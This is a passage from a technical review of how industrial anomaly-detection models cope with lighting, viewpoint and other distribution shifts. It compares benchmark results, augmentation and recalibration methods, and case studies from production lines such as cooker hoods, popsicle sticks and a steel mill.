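$$\text{ARD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\left(0,\; A_k - A_{\text{source}}\right).$$

$A_k$ is the AUROC on target set $k$, and $K$ is the number of target sets. For PatchCore on the metal parts, $A_{\text{source}}$ is 87.9%. Three changes raised the score, and the other three lowered it by 7.0, 13.1 and 4.4 points, which gives an ARD of −4.1. Counting gains as zero prevents an improvement in one condition from hiding a failure in another. But the measure still favours detectors that start near chance, because they have few points to lose.

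| Product | PatchCore: source, ARD | Reverse Distillation: source, ARD | GNL: source, ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal parts | 87.9, −4.1 | 89.6, −8.6 | 89.5, −8.4 |
| Packets | 100.0, −26.3 | 93.0, −24.6 | 99.9, −24.5 |
| Circuit boards | 96.3, −28.7 | 99.7, −40.3 | 100.0, −72.1 |

On the circuit boards, the three detectors rank in the opposite order by robustness as by source score. GNL ranks almost every defective board above every good one in the source set, but then loses 72 points on average. Its ARD improved greatly, to −36.3, with images of 512 × 512 pixels instead of 256 × 256.

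Pemula and colleagues argue that computed changes often fail to capture real variation. In their comparison, computed changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise on MVTec AD lowered PatchCore's score by an average of only 0.9 points, far less than the real changes in RobustAD did. In contrast, Baitieva and colleagues found that scores fell more on altered images than on the real changes in AeBAD. But the products also differed within each comparison, and people chose how strong every change was, so neither comparison shows that real changes are generally harder or easier than computed ones.

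Some RobustAD results are so far below chance that harder-to-see defects alone can't explain them. Under changed lighting on the circuit boards, GNL's AUROC was 20.2%, and that of an older method, PaDiM, was 10.4%. If the lighting had completely hidden the defects, AUROC would have been about 50%. With 120 good boards and a similar number of defective ones, random variation would rarely move it by even 10 points. Both methods must have systematically scored the good boards as more abnormal than the defective ones. This may have happened because the good and defective boards were not spread evenly over the three times of day, in which case AUROC partly measures when the photographs were taken.

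The metal parts show a milder form of the problem. PatchCore's AUROC was 8.7 points higher under changed lighting, and the other detectors improved too. The new light may have made dents easier to see, or that test set may have contained easier defects. The researchers could not photograph the same metal plate in every condition, so we can't tell which from the scores alone, as we could with the matched scenes in MVTec AD 2.

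### Which lighting does the damage

The mixed set of MVTec AD 2 gives one score for all lighting conditions. Liang and Osorio Rivera used the labelled public set to score each condition separately. They tested INP-Former, a detector that summarises the normal patterns in each test image as a few *prototypes*, reconstructs the image's features from them and treats poor reconstruction as a sign of a defect. They compared a model using one prototype per image with one using the default six.

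The table gives the change from regular light in percentage points. The conditions called "shift" are other lighting changes, and the same name can refer to different changes for different products. AU-PRO is again computed up to a false-positive rate of 0.05.

| Condition | Products | AUROC, one prototype | AUROC, six | AU-PRO, one prototype | AU-PRO, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | 8 | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
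| Underexposed | 8 | −2.6 | −4.0 | −3.1 | −4.7 |
| Shift 1 | 8 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | 7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Shift 3 | 7 | −6.7 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −5.9 |
| Shift 4 | 1 | +6.7 | +12.0 | −8.9 | −13.2 |

Underexposure lowered both measures for both models, while overexposure barely mattered, probably because few pixels reached their maximum value.

Which model is more robust depends on the measure. Under shifts 1 and 3, the model with six prototypes lost less AUROC, but the model with one prototype lost less AU-PRO. A factory that only sorts parts and one that also needs to locate the defect could reasonably choose different models. The results on the private sets are consistent with the AU-PRO result: the model with one prototype fell from 37.1% to 34.0%, and the model with six fell from 34.5% to 28.5%.

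Losses differed widely between products, which the averages do not show. Almost all of the loss in AU-PRO from underexposure came from vials and fruit jelly. With six prototypes, vials lost 19.5 points and fruit jelly 16.4, while no other product lost as much as one point. Underexposure barely affected the results for walnuts, but under shift 1 their AUROC fell from 94.7% to 56.7% with six prototypes and from 92.7% to 55.3% with one. An engineer who tested walnuts only by dimming the lamp would have missed this drop.

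Other products appear stable because the detector barely worked on them even in regular light, where the model with one prototype had an AUROC of 51.1% on cans and 36.0% on wall plugs. Changed lighting can't lower a score much when it is already at or below chance, so these two products pull the average change towards zero.

The samples are also small. Each product has 15 defective images and 4 to 12 good ones per condition, and Liang and Osorio Rivera trained each model with a single random seed. With four good images, each one determines a quarter of the AUROC. With five, an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about 15 points. Using the same scenes in every condition removes some of this noise from the differences between conditions. The walnut result is large enough to take seriously, especially since it appears in both models, but a change of two or three points in one product can't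 be distinguished from noise.

### Scores that move between lights

Computing AUROC separately for each condition misses failures in which a change of light shifts all the anomaly scores together. Efe and Temizel therefore split the total fall in AUROC into two parts. The *within-condition drop* is the fall from the regular AUROC to the average of the AUROCs for the separate conditions. The *cross-condition drop* is the further fall when images from all conditions are ranked together.

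CSAD and SALAD had similar total losses on the altered images but failed in different ways. CSAD lost 29.6 points, 22.7 of them within conditions, while SALAD lost 34.1, 23.3 of them between conditions. Setting a separate threshold for each condition could recover much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's.

The same calculation works for the real lighting changes in the public set of MVTec AD 2, using the AUROC that Liang and Osorio Rivera report for every product and condition. Here the middle column includes regular light.

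| INP-Former model | Regular light | Average of separate conditions | All conditions in one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 69.7 | 67.3 | 65.8 |
| Six prototypes | 68.2 | 67.0 | 63.4 |

The two models score almost equally when the images from each condition are ranked separately. When all the images are ranked together, the model with six prototypes falls 2.4 points behind. Its scores apparently shift more when the light changes, which would make it harder to run with one fixed threshold. With so few good images and one seed per model, the gap could still be due to chance in training. A factory should look at both the separate and the pooled scores, since either one alone could lead it to treat the models as equivalent or to misjudge the remedy.

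### Blades, loose objects and camera angles

Mechanics inspect the blades of an aircraft engine through a borehole, and the position of the hole changes both the view and the light. The AeBAD data set, from *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), imitates these changes. Its first part shows single blades, some from real engines and some full-size replicas. It has 521 training images of good blades and four test sets: one like the training images (689 images), one with new backgrounds (305), one with new lighting (273) and one from camera positions that mirror those used in training (372). The second part contains video frames of blades rotating on an engine disc, filmed from new angles.

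Changed conditions raised the anomaly scores of defect-free metal for every detector Zhang and colleagues tried, and caused many false positives. The four older methods score a whole image by the highest value in its anomaly map, so one unfamiliar patch of background is enough to reject a good blade. Detectors trained on artificial defects missed small defects on the blades, because the blades are not aligned in the images and most of the artificial defects landed on the background, where they were easy to spot.

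Newer detectors do much better on these images. *NFAD* (2026) reports an image AUROC of 91.0% on the single blades, 6.4 points above the best competing method. Locating the defects remains difficult. The method's pixel AUROC was 94.9%, but its best F1 over all thresholds was only 20.0%.

*RAD* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) includes changes in viewpoint, uneven lighting and blur. Its anomalies are foreign objects on a work platform, so the task is closer to checking for a forgotten tool than to finding a scratch. A tool is usually larger than a scratch and has its own outline, so it may remain easy to see under blur that would erase a scratch. A separate data set, also called *RAD* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2024), consists of observations by a robot.

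M2AD (2025) combines many viewpoints with many lighting settings. This matters for shiny parts, where a scratch's visibility depends on the positions of both the camera and the lamp. A data set that varies only one of these at a time can't show how the two interact.

### Harder products or changed light

Comparing scores from two benchmarks is a poor way to measure distribution shift. With the default six prototypes, INP-Former's image AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on the public set of MVTec AD 2. The difference of about 36 points can't be attributed to varied lighting alone, because Heckler-Kram and colleagues also made MVTec AD 2 harder in other ways. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects and products whose good examples differ widely. Some products are also lit from behind or from the side, even in the regular images.

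INP-Former's AUROC on MVTec AD 2 was only 68.2% even in regular light. About 31 points of the 36-point drop therefore occurred with no change in lighting, so a change in lighting can explain at most the other 5.

### Steam, dirty lenses and seasons

The main variations in these data sets correspond to only some of the changes a factory meets.

| Data set | Main variations | Closest change in a factory |
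|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD 2 | Exposure and other lighting | Fading or displaced lamp, stray light |
| RobustAD | Lighting, shadows, white balance, position, rotation, scale, background | Daylight, badly placed part, moved camera |
| AeBAD | Background, lighting, viewpoint | Moved camera or lamp |
| RAD (Cheng and colleagues) | Viewpoint, uneven lighting, blur | Moved camera, poor focus |
| M2AD | Viewpoint combined with lighting | Moved camera and lamp |

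None of them lists steam among its variations, and an underexposed photograph doesn't reproduce steam's drifting plumes or the contrast it removes. Halving the exposure reduces the brightness of the metal from 120 to 60 and of the scratch from 90 to 45, so the scratch is still 25% darker than the metal. The pale steam in the earlier example changed the original values to 152 and 134, a difference of only 12%. A detector that adjusts for overall brightness could therefore handle underexposure but fail on steam.

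Lens dirt is also absent. RAD's blur looks most like it, but poor focus mainly removes fine detail, while a film of oil mainly lowers contrast. Photographs taken under a few separate conditions also can't show how dirt builds up between cleanings, even if one condition looks like a dirty lens.

The circuit boards photographed in the morning, afternoon and evening come closest to a test of seasonal change. They show how much daylight can matter over a day, but not what happens when a low winter sun, cold air and a new batch of material arrive together. Lighting changes in MVTec AD 2 might resemble some of the sun's effects, but they can't be used to estimate how often those effects would occur, because the mixed set draws its conditions at random. A factory might have stray sunlight for twenty minutes a day in January and none in June.

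## What augmentation gains on ordinary and shifted test sets

Developers who have no photographs of parts under a fading lamp can darken their training images instead. To measure the effect, they need four scores: with and without augmentation, on regular images and on shifted ones. In the earlier steam example, augmentation lowered model Q's score by 0.2 points in clear air and raised it by 14 in steam, so a developer with only the regular scores would have had reason to reject it. Published experiments on inspection images seldom report all four scores. Many change the network, the image size and the post-processing along with the augmentation, and others report one combined score for regular and changed light.

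### How altered images change an anomaly detector

With augmentation, a supervised classifier trains on altered images that keep their original labels, so it learns to give the same answer despite the changes. An anomaly detector trains only on images of good parts, so augmentation widens the range of images it treats as normal.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RoBiS*, used augmentation of this kind to train INP-Former for MVTec AD 2. They alter half of the training samples and leave the rest in regular light. An altered sample first receives random noise $\varepsilon$ with a standard deviation of 15 grey levels. The software then multiplies every pixel by the same factor and cuts off values outside the range from 0 to 255:

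$$\hat I = \text{clamp}\left(2^{\lambda}\,(I+\varepsilon)\right), \qquad -0.2 \le \lambda \le 0.2.$$

The factor $2^{\lambda}$ ranges from 0.87 to 1.15, so defect-free metal with a pixel value of 120 varies between about 104 and 138 before noise is added. A lamp that lost 20% of its output would lower that value to 96, which is outside the range. Li and colleagues also wanted to prepare for additional light sources, but a single factor for the whole image can't reproduce the effect of a second lamp, which brightens some areas more than others.

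*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) applies augmentation to a detector that isn't trained in the usual sense. Like PatchCore, SuperADD compares new images with a store of features from good parts. Augmentation adds features from altered images of good parts, so a patch in changed light may have a close match in the store. To keep the store small, the software counts how many of each feature's 100 nearest neighbours are closer than average and keeps the features with the fewest. This probably retains more features from unusual brightness levels, since they have fewer close neighbours.

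In SuperADD, Roming and colleagues multiply pixel values by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 to imitate different exposure times. They describe doing this after a standard normalisation step that subtracts an average grey level of roughly 115, so the factor scales each pixel's distance from that average. For example, a factor of 0.8 moves metal at grey level 120 to 119 and a scratch at 90 to 95, whereas dimming the lamp to 80% would give 96 and 72. Both reduce the contrast from 30 to 24, but the augmentation hardly darkens the metal. If the code follows the description, the augmentation trains the detector for reduced contrast more than for dim light.

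### One ablation on mixed light

In an ablation, Li and colleagues tested their method with and without augmentation on the public test set of MVTec AD 2. Augmentation raised the F1-max (the best F1 at any threshold) from 33.6% to 35.5%. They report scores only for the whole set, which mixes images taken under regular and changed light. The 1.9-point gain could have come mainly from the images under changed light, as intended, or partly from the regular images if the extra variety helped there too.

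Other components contributed more. RoBiS cuts each image into overlapping windows of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels before shrinking them to 518 × 518, because the smallest defect in the data covers only 5 pixels. Removing the windows lowered F1-max by 3.7 points. The largest gain came from Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects, which RoBiS uses to redraw each suspected defect. Together with thresholds adapted to each anomaly map, it raised segmentation F1 from 34.4% to 46.9%, mainly by filling in the interiors of defects on fabric.

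Segment Anything also complicates the comparison between the two private test sets. RoBiS scored 51.00% on the regular set and 46.52% on the mixed set, but Li and colleagues used the largest version of Segment Anything on the regular set and the smallest on the mixed set. Fabric accounts for about two fifths of the drop, as its F1 fell from 87.46% to 73.37%. Its AU-PRO, which is calculated from the anomaly maps before any redrawing, barely changed (79.45% and 79.27%). The lighting therefore did little harm to the fabric maps, and the loss probably came from the threshold or the redrawing.

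The anomaly maps themselves got much worse on wall plugs. AU-PRO fell from 62.20% to 24.77%, a drop that accounts for about three fifths of the method's average loss on that measure. RoBiS used augmentation throughout, but varying brightness from 0.87 to 1.15 and adding noise did not prevent this drop.

### Competition entries in 2025 and 2026

RoBiS came second in VAND 3.0, the 2025 competition on MVTec AD 2. SuperADD entered the 2026 edition, VAND 4.0, which required the same architecture and settings for all eight products. The table gives segmentation F1 in percent on the two private sets.

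| Entry | Year | Regular light | Mixed light | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperADD | 2026 | 57.42 | 54.35 | 5.3% |
| ISVL | 2025 | 53.81 | 51.43 | 4.4% |
| RoBiS | 2025 | 51.00 | 46.52 | 8.8% |
| ASEG | 2025 | 50.43 | 44.49 | 11.8% |
| SuperAD | 2025 | 47.75 | 43.19 | 9.6% |
| Filter-Former | 2025 | 44.43 | 39.68 | 10.7% |

Heckler-Kram and colleagues, who organised the 2025 competition, say that extensive augmentation widened the range of lighting that the detectors treat as normal. They suggest that more augmentation might close the remaining gap between the two test sets.

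The entries support this only weakly. Filter-Former used extensive augmentation and lost 10.7% of its score in mixed light. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with no augmentation step, yet that entry lost slightly less, 9.6%. ISVL had the smallest drop, and the organisers attribute its success to dividing images into tiles and cleaning up the resulting maps. Even Reverse Distillation, a much weaker baseline, lost only 7.7%.

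RoBiS beat the best baseline by 29.2 points on the regular lighting set and by 29.8 points on the mixed set, so an ordinary held-out set would have shown nearly all of the improvement. This pattern is consistent with a generally better detector, because augmentation that helped only under changed lighting would have raised only the mixed score.

SuperADD and SuperAD are more alike, since Roming and colleagues based SuperADD on SuperAD's design. SuperADD scored 9.7 points higher than SuperAD in regular light and 11.2 points higher in mixed light, a difference of 1.5 points. Augmentation is one possible cause, but Roming and colleagues also replaced the pretrained network DINOv2 with the newer and larger DINOv3, processed images in overlapping patches, drew stored features from nearly all training images instead of 16, and changed the threshold and the post-processing. They don't report a score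 without the augmentation.

The change of pretrained network alone could make a difference of more than 1.5 points. *NFAD*, a 2026 paper on a different detector, compares pretrained networks on AeBAD's single blades. Before any correction for changed conditions, image AUROC was 63.0% with DINOv2 and 86.7% with DINOv3, though a revised version of DINOv2 reached about 85%.

If the brightness augmentation produced SuperADD's extra gain, it helped fabric far more than the other seven products. On fabric, SuperAD's score fell by 12.1 points between regular and mixed light, while SuperADD's fell by only 2.3, a real improvement in robustness. On cans, the fall also shrank, from 15.4 points to 11.2, but only because SuperADD started from a lower score. It scored 11.59% in regular light and 0.38% in mixed light, both below SuperAD's scores. On wall plugs and walnuts, SuperADD's score fell more than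 SuperAD's.

### A public set that misleads

Competitors tune their methods on the public set, whose labels they have. For wall plugs, that set was a very poor guide to private scores, even though it contains changed light and so should be a better guide than a set in regular light alone. SuperADD's F1 was 79.16% on the public set, 26.43% on the private set in regular light and 18.38% in mixed light. The score was 53 points lower on the private set even in regular light, and it fell another 8 points in mixed light.

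Roming and colleagues attribute the gap to harder private samples, which have subtler defects and few defective pixels in total. When defects cover little of the images, a modest number of false-positive pixels is enough to lower precision sharply.

Public scores can also be lower than private ones. SuperADD scored 0.00% on the public cans and 11.59% on the private ones in regular light, and its fruit jelly score rose from 54.68% to 68.03%. Zhang and colleagues chose SuperAD's thresholds on the public images, yet reported 28.22% on public fabric and 77.4% on private fabric. A developer who compared two augmentation schemes on these small public sets could easily choose the wrong one, because a test set can have the right lighting but unrepresentative defects.

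### Solar panels photographed by two providers

An older experiment from outside manufacturing gives the four scores. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition of Remote Sensing*, trained networks to recognise rooftop solar panels in aerial photographs. Both Google and IGN, the French mapping agency, had photographed more than 8,000 of the installations in their data, so the panels and roofs are the same but the cameras, processing and weather differ. They reduced Google's images to IGN's resolution, trained the same network on them with several kinds of augmentation, and tested it on images from both providers.

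AutoAugment uses a combination of image changes that worked well in an automated search. RandAugment chooses changes at random, and AugMix blends altered versions of an image with the original. Each test set has 4,321 images. Each error count below is the sum of the paper's false positives and false negatives.

| Training images | Google: F1 | Google: errors | IGN: F1 | IGN: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
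| No special augmentation | 0.98 | 75 | 0.44 | 1,434 |
| AutoAugment | 0.98 | 75 | 0.46 | 1,405 |
| AugMix | 0.98 | 73 | 0.48 | 1,379 |
| RandAugment | 0.98 | 72 | 0.51 | 1,334 |
| Blur | 0.82 | 727 | 0.74 | 1,270 |
| Blur and wavelet changes | 0.90 | 388 | 0.58 | 1,311 |

RandAugment removed 3 errors on the Google images and 100 on the IGN images. A developer with only Google's held-out set would see the same F1 score in each of the first four rows and might drop the augmentation as useless. A network trained on IGN's own images made 511 errors on them, so RandAugment closed only about a ninth of the gap caused by the change of provider. AutoAugment's 29 fewer errors could be due to chance in training.

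Kasmi and colleagues found that the networks relied on fine detail that IGN's images lack, so they blurred the training images until that detail disappeared. They chose the amount of blur by comparing images from the two providers by eye, so this method used information about the shifted set that the general-purpose schemes didn't have. F1 on the IGN images rose to 0.74, but the number of errors on Google's images increased almost tenfold. They blurred every training image equally, so the network probably received no sharp images before the Google test. Altering only half of the samples, as in RoBiS, would keep images with the regular appearance in the training data.

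Despite its F1 of 0.74, the blurred network also raised many false alarms. It found 98% of the panels in the IGN images but wrongly reported a panel in 51% of the images without one. A factory inspection system with that false-alarm rate would discard about half of all good parts. The network's precision was 0.6 (the paper calls this value recall, but its counts show that it is precision). With this mix of images, reporting a panel every time would give an F1 of 0.61, higher than any of the general-purpose schemes achieved.

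### Shadows in industrial scenes

In *Industrial Scene Change Detection using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Atghaei, Rahnama and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compare two photographs of a workplace, taken by a fixed camera at different times, and mark objects that somebody had added or removed, such as a missing fire extinguisher. Shadows move during the day and can look like such changes, so the researchers added random shadow patterns to training images without altering the labels, so that the network would learn to ignore shadows.

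When they added these shadows and more varied lighting to the training data, recall rose from 0.47 to 0.67 and precision fell from 0.68 to 0.61. For every 100 real changes, the network found 67 instead of 47, but its false alarms rose from about 22 to about 43. The reported F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.61, although the new precision and recall give 0.64.

The gain from augmentation was in recall, which is surprising because a network that has learned to ignore shadows should raise fewer false alarms. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, because lowering it raises recall and usually reduces precision. But Atghaei and colleagues plot precision against recall over many thresholds, and the area under the curve is larger with augmentation, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the result.

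The test set contains 156 pairs of photographs without shadows and 152 with them, so the researchers could have answered the question directly. However, their comparison combines the two groups. They also removed the artificial shadows and the varied lighting together, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### When augmentation hides defects

Because an anomaly detector treats every altered good part as normal, an alteration that resembles a defect teaches it to accept that defect. Suppose a simple detector flags a pixel only if its value lies outside the range seen in training at that position. If augmentation multiplies brightness by factors from $1-a$ to $1+a$, sound metal at 120 covers values from $120(1-a)$ to $120(1+a)$. A scratch that reflects a share $s$ less light has a value of $120(1-s)$, and the detector misses it when

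$$a \ge s.$$

The bracket's scratch reflects 25% less light than normal metal and has a value of 90. With RoBiS's range, the darkest normal metal is about 104, so the scratch is 14 levels darker. A plain brightness range of 0.8 to 1.2 lowers the darkest normal value to 96, which reduces the gap to 6 levels, and a range of 0.75 to 1.25 lowers it to 90, the same as the scratch. A fainter scratch that reflects only 10% less light would fall within the normal range in all three cases.

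Detectors that compare neighbouring pixels cope better with changes in overall brightness, because multiplying both pixels by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. Noise is a bigger problem for them. With a standard deviation of 15 levels in each pixel, two neighbours on flawless metal typically differ by about 21 levels, not far below the 30-level difference at a real pinhole. A long scratch is easier to tell from noise because many dark pixels in a row rarely occur by chance. Artificial shadows carry a similar risk to noise because they can resemble oil stains.

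These calculations describe deliberately simple detectors, whereas a network such as INP-Former responds to more than single pixel values. The solar-panel network with blur does show the harm in practice, although it is a classifier. On Google's regular images it missed 294 panels, while the network without blur missed 39, because the blur had removed detail that helps to recognise a panel. A fall in recall on regular images is therefore a useful sign that augmentation has gone too far. An anomaly detector's validation images cannot show such a fall because they contain no defects.

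### Filtering out the effects of lighting

The altered images can also serve to measure the effects of lighting instead of training the detector to accept them. The detector in *NFAD* learns from unaltered good parts. Like Reverse Distillation, it trains one network, the student, to reproduce the features of a pretrained one, the teacher. The software then alters good images by changing their brightness, contrast, colour, shading or background, and records how the teacher's features move. It keeps the 32 main directions of movement, out of 768 dimensions in all. For a new part, it takes the difference $r$ between teacher and student and removes the component along those directions:

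$$r' = r - VV^{\top}r,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the 32 directions.

Removing lighting also removes evidence of defects. On the AeBAD blades, the 32 directions contained 42.0% of the squared difference on defective patches and 42.1% on good ones, compared with an expected 4.2% for random directions. They also contained 58% of the average difference between defective and good patches. The filter works because it shrinks the differences on defective and good patches by similar proportions, so most defects still stand out. Locating a defect is more sensitive to this loss, so for that task the method removes fewer directions, and it removes less when the suspicious area is small.

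Removing 64 directions instead of 16 raised image AUROC on AeBAD from 89.8% to 91.4% but lowered AU-PRO from 91.1% to 90.0%. These differences are much larger than the standard deviations across five training runs of the standard version, which were 0.15 and 0.12 points. Although the experiment tested filtering rather than augmentation, it supports the same concern that features responding to lighting also help reveal defects.

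The standard version of the filter raised average image AUROC on AeBAD from 86.7% to 91.0%. That average includes blades photographed under the same conditions as the training images. The gain was 0.7 points on both MVTec AD and VisA, two benchmarks with controlled lighting.

A test on altered VisA images separates the two effects better, because the same parts appear before and after the change. On the original images, AUROC was 98.8% with and without the filter. Under stronger alterations, the filter added up to 5.9 points for contrast changes and 4.5 for noise. The contrast gain is partly due to similar alterations in the search for the 32 directions. That search did not include noise added across the whole image, so the noise gain is better evidence that the filter generalises.

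### Recalibrating with a few good parts

Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, start from photographs of the new conditions. An inspector confirms that up to eight parts under the new light are good. At each position in the image, the software finds the directions in which the features of these parts differ from one another, at most seven for eight parts. It then removes those directions from both the stored training features and each new image, without retraining the pretrained network. If $\mu$ is the average feature of the eight parts at that position and the columns of $V$ are the directions, a feature $f$ becomes

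$$f' = f - VV^{\top}(f-\mu).$$

A change that affects all eight parts equally stays in $\mu$, so the method removes only what varies among them. For example, it would learn little about dimming from eight parts under a lamp dimmed by the same amount for all of them.

The table gives image AUROC in percent before and after each correction. SPARC works with existing detectors, and the table includes three of them. AnomalyDINO and SubspaceAD compare parts with normal features from DINOv2.

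| Correction and detector | MVTec AD 2 | AeBAD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFAD | – | 86.7 → 91.0 | 98.2 → 98.9 |
| SPARC, PatchCore | 68.7 → 83.6 | 64.1 → 66.3 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| SPARC, AnomalyDINO | 71.7 → 82.0 | 71.7 → 73.5 | 95.3 → 93.7 |
| SPARC, SubspaceAD | 70.9 → 85.8 | 73.6 → 88.1 | 98.1 → 98.2 |

Across seven detectors, SPARC raised AUROC on the two shifted datasets by an average of 13.8 points. On VisA, which has no deliberate shift, it made little difference and sometimes slightly reduced performance, so tests on ordinary images alone would not show its benefit.

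The gains on MVTec AD 2 are probably larger than a factory would see. Han and colleagues drew the eight calibration images at random from the good images in the test data and scored the detector on the rest. MVTec AD 2 shows each scene under several lighting conditions, so a calibration image and a test image can show the same parts in the same positions. If a product had five good scenes, each photographed under five lighting conditions, eight random images would include about 88% of the scenes on average. The correction would then remove features peculiar to those scenes as well as the effects of lighting, and make the remaining good images look more normal than images of new parts would. When the researchers kept all images of a calibration scene out of the test, the gains in AUROC shrank but stayed positive for most detectors, and the results for locating defects were mixed.

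SPARC also receives eight images that the uncorrected detectors lack. To allow for this, Han and colleagues gave the same images to simpler methods that adjust the averages and spreads of features over the whole image. On three detectors, these methods changed AUROC on the shifted sets by between −0.5 and +1.8 points, compared with +12.9 for SPARC. One of them raised AU-PRO by 4.0 points, more than SPARC's 3.4, so the better correction depends on whether the factory needs to sort parts or locate defects.

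SPARC treats all variation among the eight good parts as a nuisance to remove. This suits a bracket in a fixed position better than loose walnuts, which differ naturally at a given position regardless of lighting. The correction also depends on the inspector correctly identifying good parts. Average AUROC still improved when the researchers replaced up to three of the eight with defective parts, but the ability to locate defects deteriorated with fewer replacements.

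## Evidence from running production lines and how it is collected

A running line produces thousands of images a day, and people can only tell which inspection decisions were right by checking the parts. The findings of the few published studies of working lines depend heavily on which parts people checked and when.

### Cooker hoods at the Silverline plant

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection station on an assembly line for cooker hoods at the Silverline factory in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera and lamps over each hood's glass and metal surfaces, and a model checks the images for defects. Another model tracks the hoods along the conveyor using a separate security camera, and starts the inspection when a hood has stood in front of the robot for more than three seconds.

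The tracking model approached 100% accuracy on its validation images, while the defect model reached about 85% against ground-truth inspections. The two models do different jobs with different cameras, and finding a whole hood is much easier than finding a scratch on it, so the gap is not a loss of accuracy between development and production.

Bright ceiling lamps caused reflections and shadows on the hoods, which made the defect model less accurate. Ünal and colleagues added and moved lamps, fitted a polarising filter to the camera and added training images taken under the new lighting. They give no accuracy from before these changes, so the study doesn't show how many errors the lighting caused or which change helped. Most of the remaining errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the lit icons on the buttons resembled defects.

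Ünal and colleagues consider 85% acceptable for a pilot because an operator checks every region the model flags. This check catches false alarms but not defects the model misses. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the hoods 82% less often than before, and the number of operators at the station fell from three to one, so a person is now less likely to notice those defects.

### Popsicle sticks and glass bottles

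*Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) follows two classifiers from development into production. One checks the text and logos printed on popsicle sticks, and the other checks glass bottles in their boxes. The engineers required an F1 of at least 90% on validation images before trying a model on the line. Both models met this requirement but did much worse in production.

The researchers retrained each model on production images, using the model's own predictions as labels. They compared retraining on all the images with retraining on a filtered selection. The table gives F1 in percent.

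| Model | Sticks: validation | Sticks: production | Bottles: validation | Bottles: production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.2 | 45.8 | 93.3 | 76.6 |
| Retrained on all images | 91.7 | 48.8 | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| Retrained on filtered images | 88.0 | 59.7 | 93.8 | 79.1 |

The production sets contain 356 stick images and 455 bottle images, all from periods when the models were performing badly, so they show how severe a failure can be but can't be used to estimate performance in an average week.

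Changed lighting explains only part of these failures. A damaged ink dispenser had smudged the prints on the sticks, a kind of defect missing from the training images. On the bottle line, the surrounding light had changed and the camera's exposure settings no longer suited it. A new defect, an open mark in the body of the bottle, had also appeared there. The scores don't separate the effect of the lighting from that of the new defects.

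The filtering has two stages. One discards images on which the model's confidence is low, and the other discards images whose features and pixel values differ too much from those of the original training images. Together they kept 59% of the stick images and 37% of the bottle images. About 15% of the labels they kept were still wrong.

Abbassi and colleagues summarise the result as an improvement of up to 14% in production without harm to the original validation results, but those two findings come from different products. The stick model gained 13.9 points in production, but its validation score fell by 5.2 points, to below the engineers' 90% minimum. The bottle model lost nothing on validation but gained only 2.5 points in production. The production scores also include images that the researchers used for retraining, so performance on the following week's images could differ.

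Abbassi and colleagues still recommend installing the retrained stick model, because the next images will probably resemble the latest ones. They also recommend alerting the maintenance team. But once somebody repairs the ink dispenser, the old kind of print returns, and the original model is probably the better choice again.

### Six months in a steel mill

Seasonal effects can only be recorded over a long period. *Process Integrated Computer Vision for Real-Time Failure Prediction in Steel Rolling Mill* (Kurrey, Pujari and Gupta, 2025) describes a camera system that ran in a steel mill for six months. The system monitors the equipment for vibrating rods and misaligned guides rather than inspecting the product's surface. It found 92.5% of the vibration problems and 90.7% of the misalignments, with a false alarm rate of 2.8%.

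These scores come from about 28,000 labelled frames recorded at ten frames per second, equivalent to only 47 minutes of continuous video. Kurrey and colleagues tested with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. If they assigned frames to the tenths at random, two frames recorded a fraction of a second apart could be split between the training and test data.

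Before the cameras were installed, the mill had about 60 cobbles a month. In a cobble, a hot bar leaves its path and stops production for about half an hour. Kurrey and colleagues credit the system with preventing nearly ten a month. That is hard to verify from one month's count, because a monthly count of random events that averages 60 typically varies by about eight.

None of these three studies gives separate error rates for winter and summer, or for production with and without steam. The steel mill could perhaps calculate them, because its system files video by date and time and logs the temperature of the cameras. Other plants may not have the necessary data. Barberena, Saiz and Barandiaran (2025), in *Handling Drift in Industrial Defect Detection Through MMD-Based Domain Adaptation*, write that plants work hard to prevent variation and seldom document it when it occurs. They simulated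 the variation for their own study.

### Why checking only the rejects misleads

Most factories check only the parts the system rejects, because those parts are already off the line and someone has to decide what to do with them. Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day, 100 of them defective. Steam then reduces the number of defective parts the system catches each day from 90 to 60, without changing the number of false rejects.

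| | Clear air | Steam |
|---|---|---|
| Defects rejected | 90 | 60 |
| Good parts rejected | 60 | 60 |
| All rejects | 150 | 120 |
| Defects passed | 10 | 40 |

Missed defects rise from 10 to 40, while rejects fall from 150 to 120, which looks like an improvement.

Checking every reject shows how many defects the system caught, but not what share of all defects that was. If it caught 60, the line may have produced 100 defects at 60% recall, with 40 missed. The process may also have improved that day and produced only about 67 defects at 90% recall, with about 7 missed.

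Even the labels on rejected parts may be wrong. *Automated Visual Inspection*, a guidance page for drug manufacturers, warns that staff who recheck rejected items by hand may pass some that are defective.

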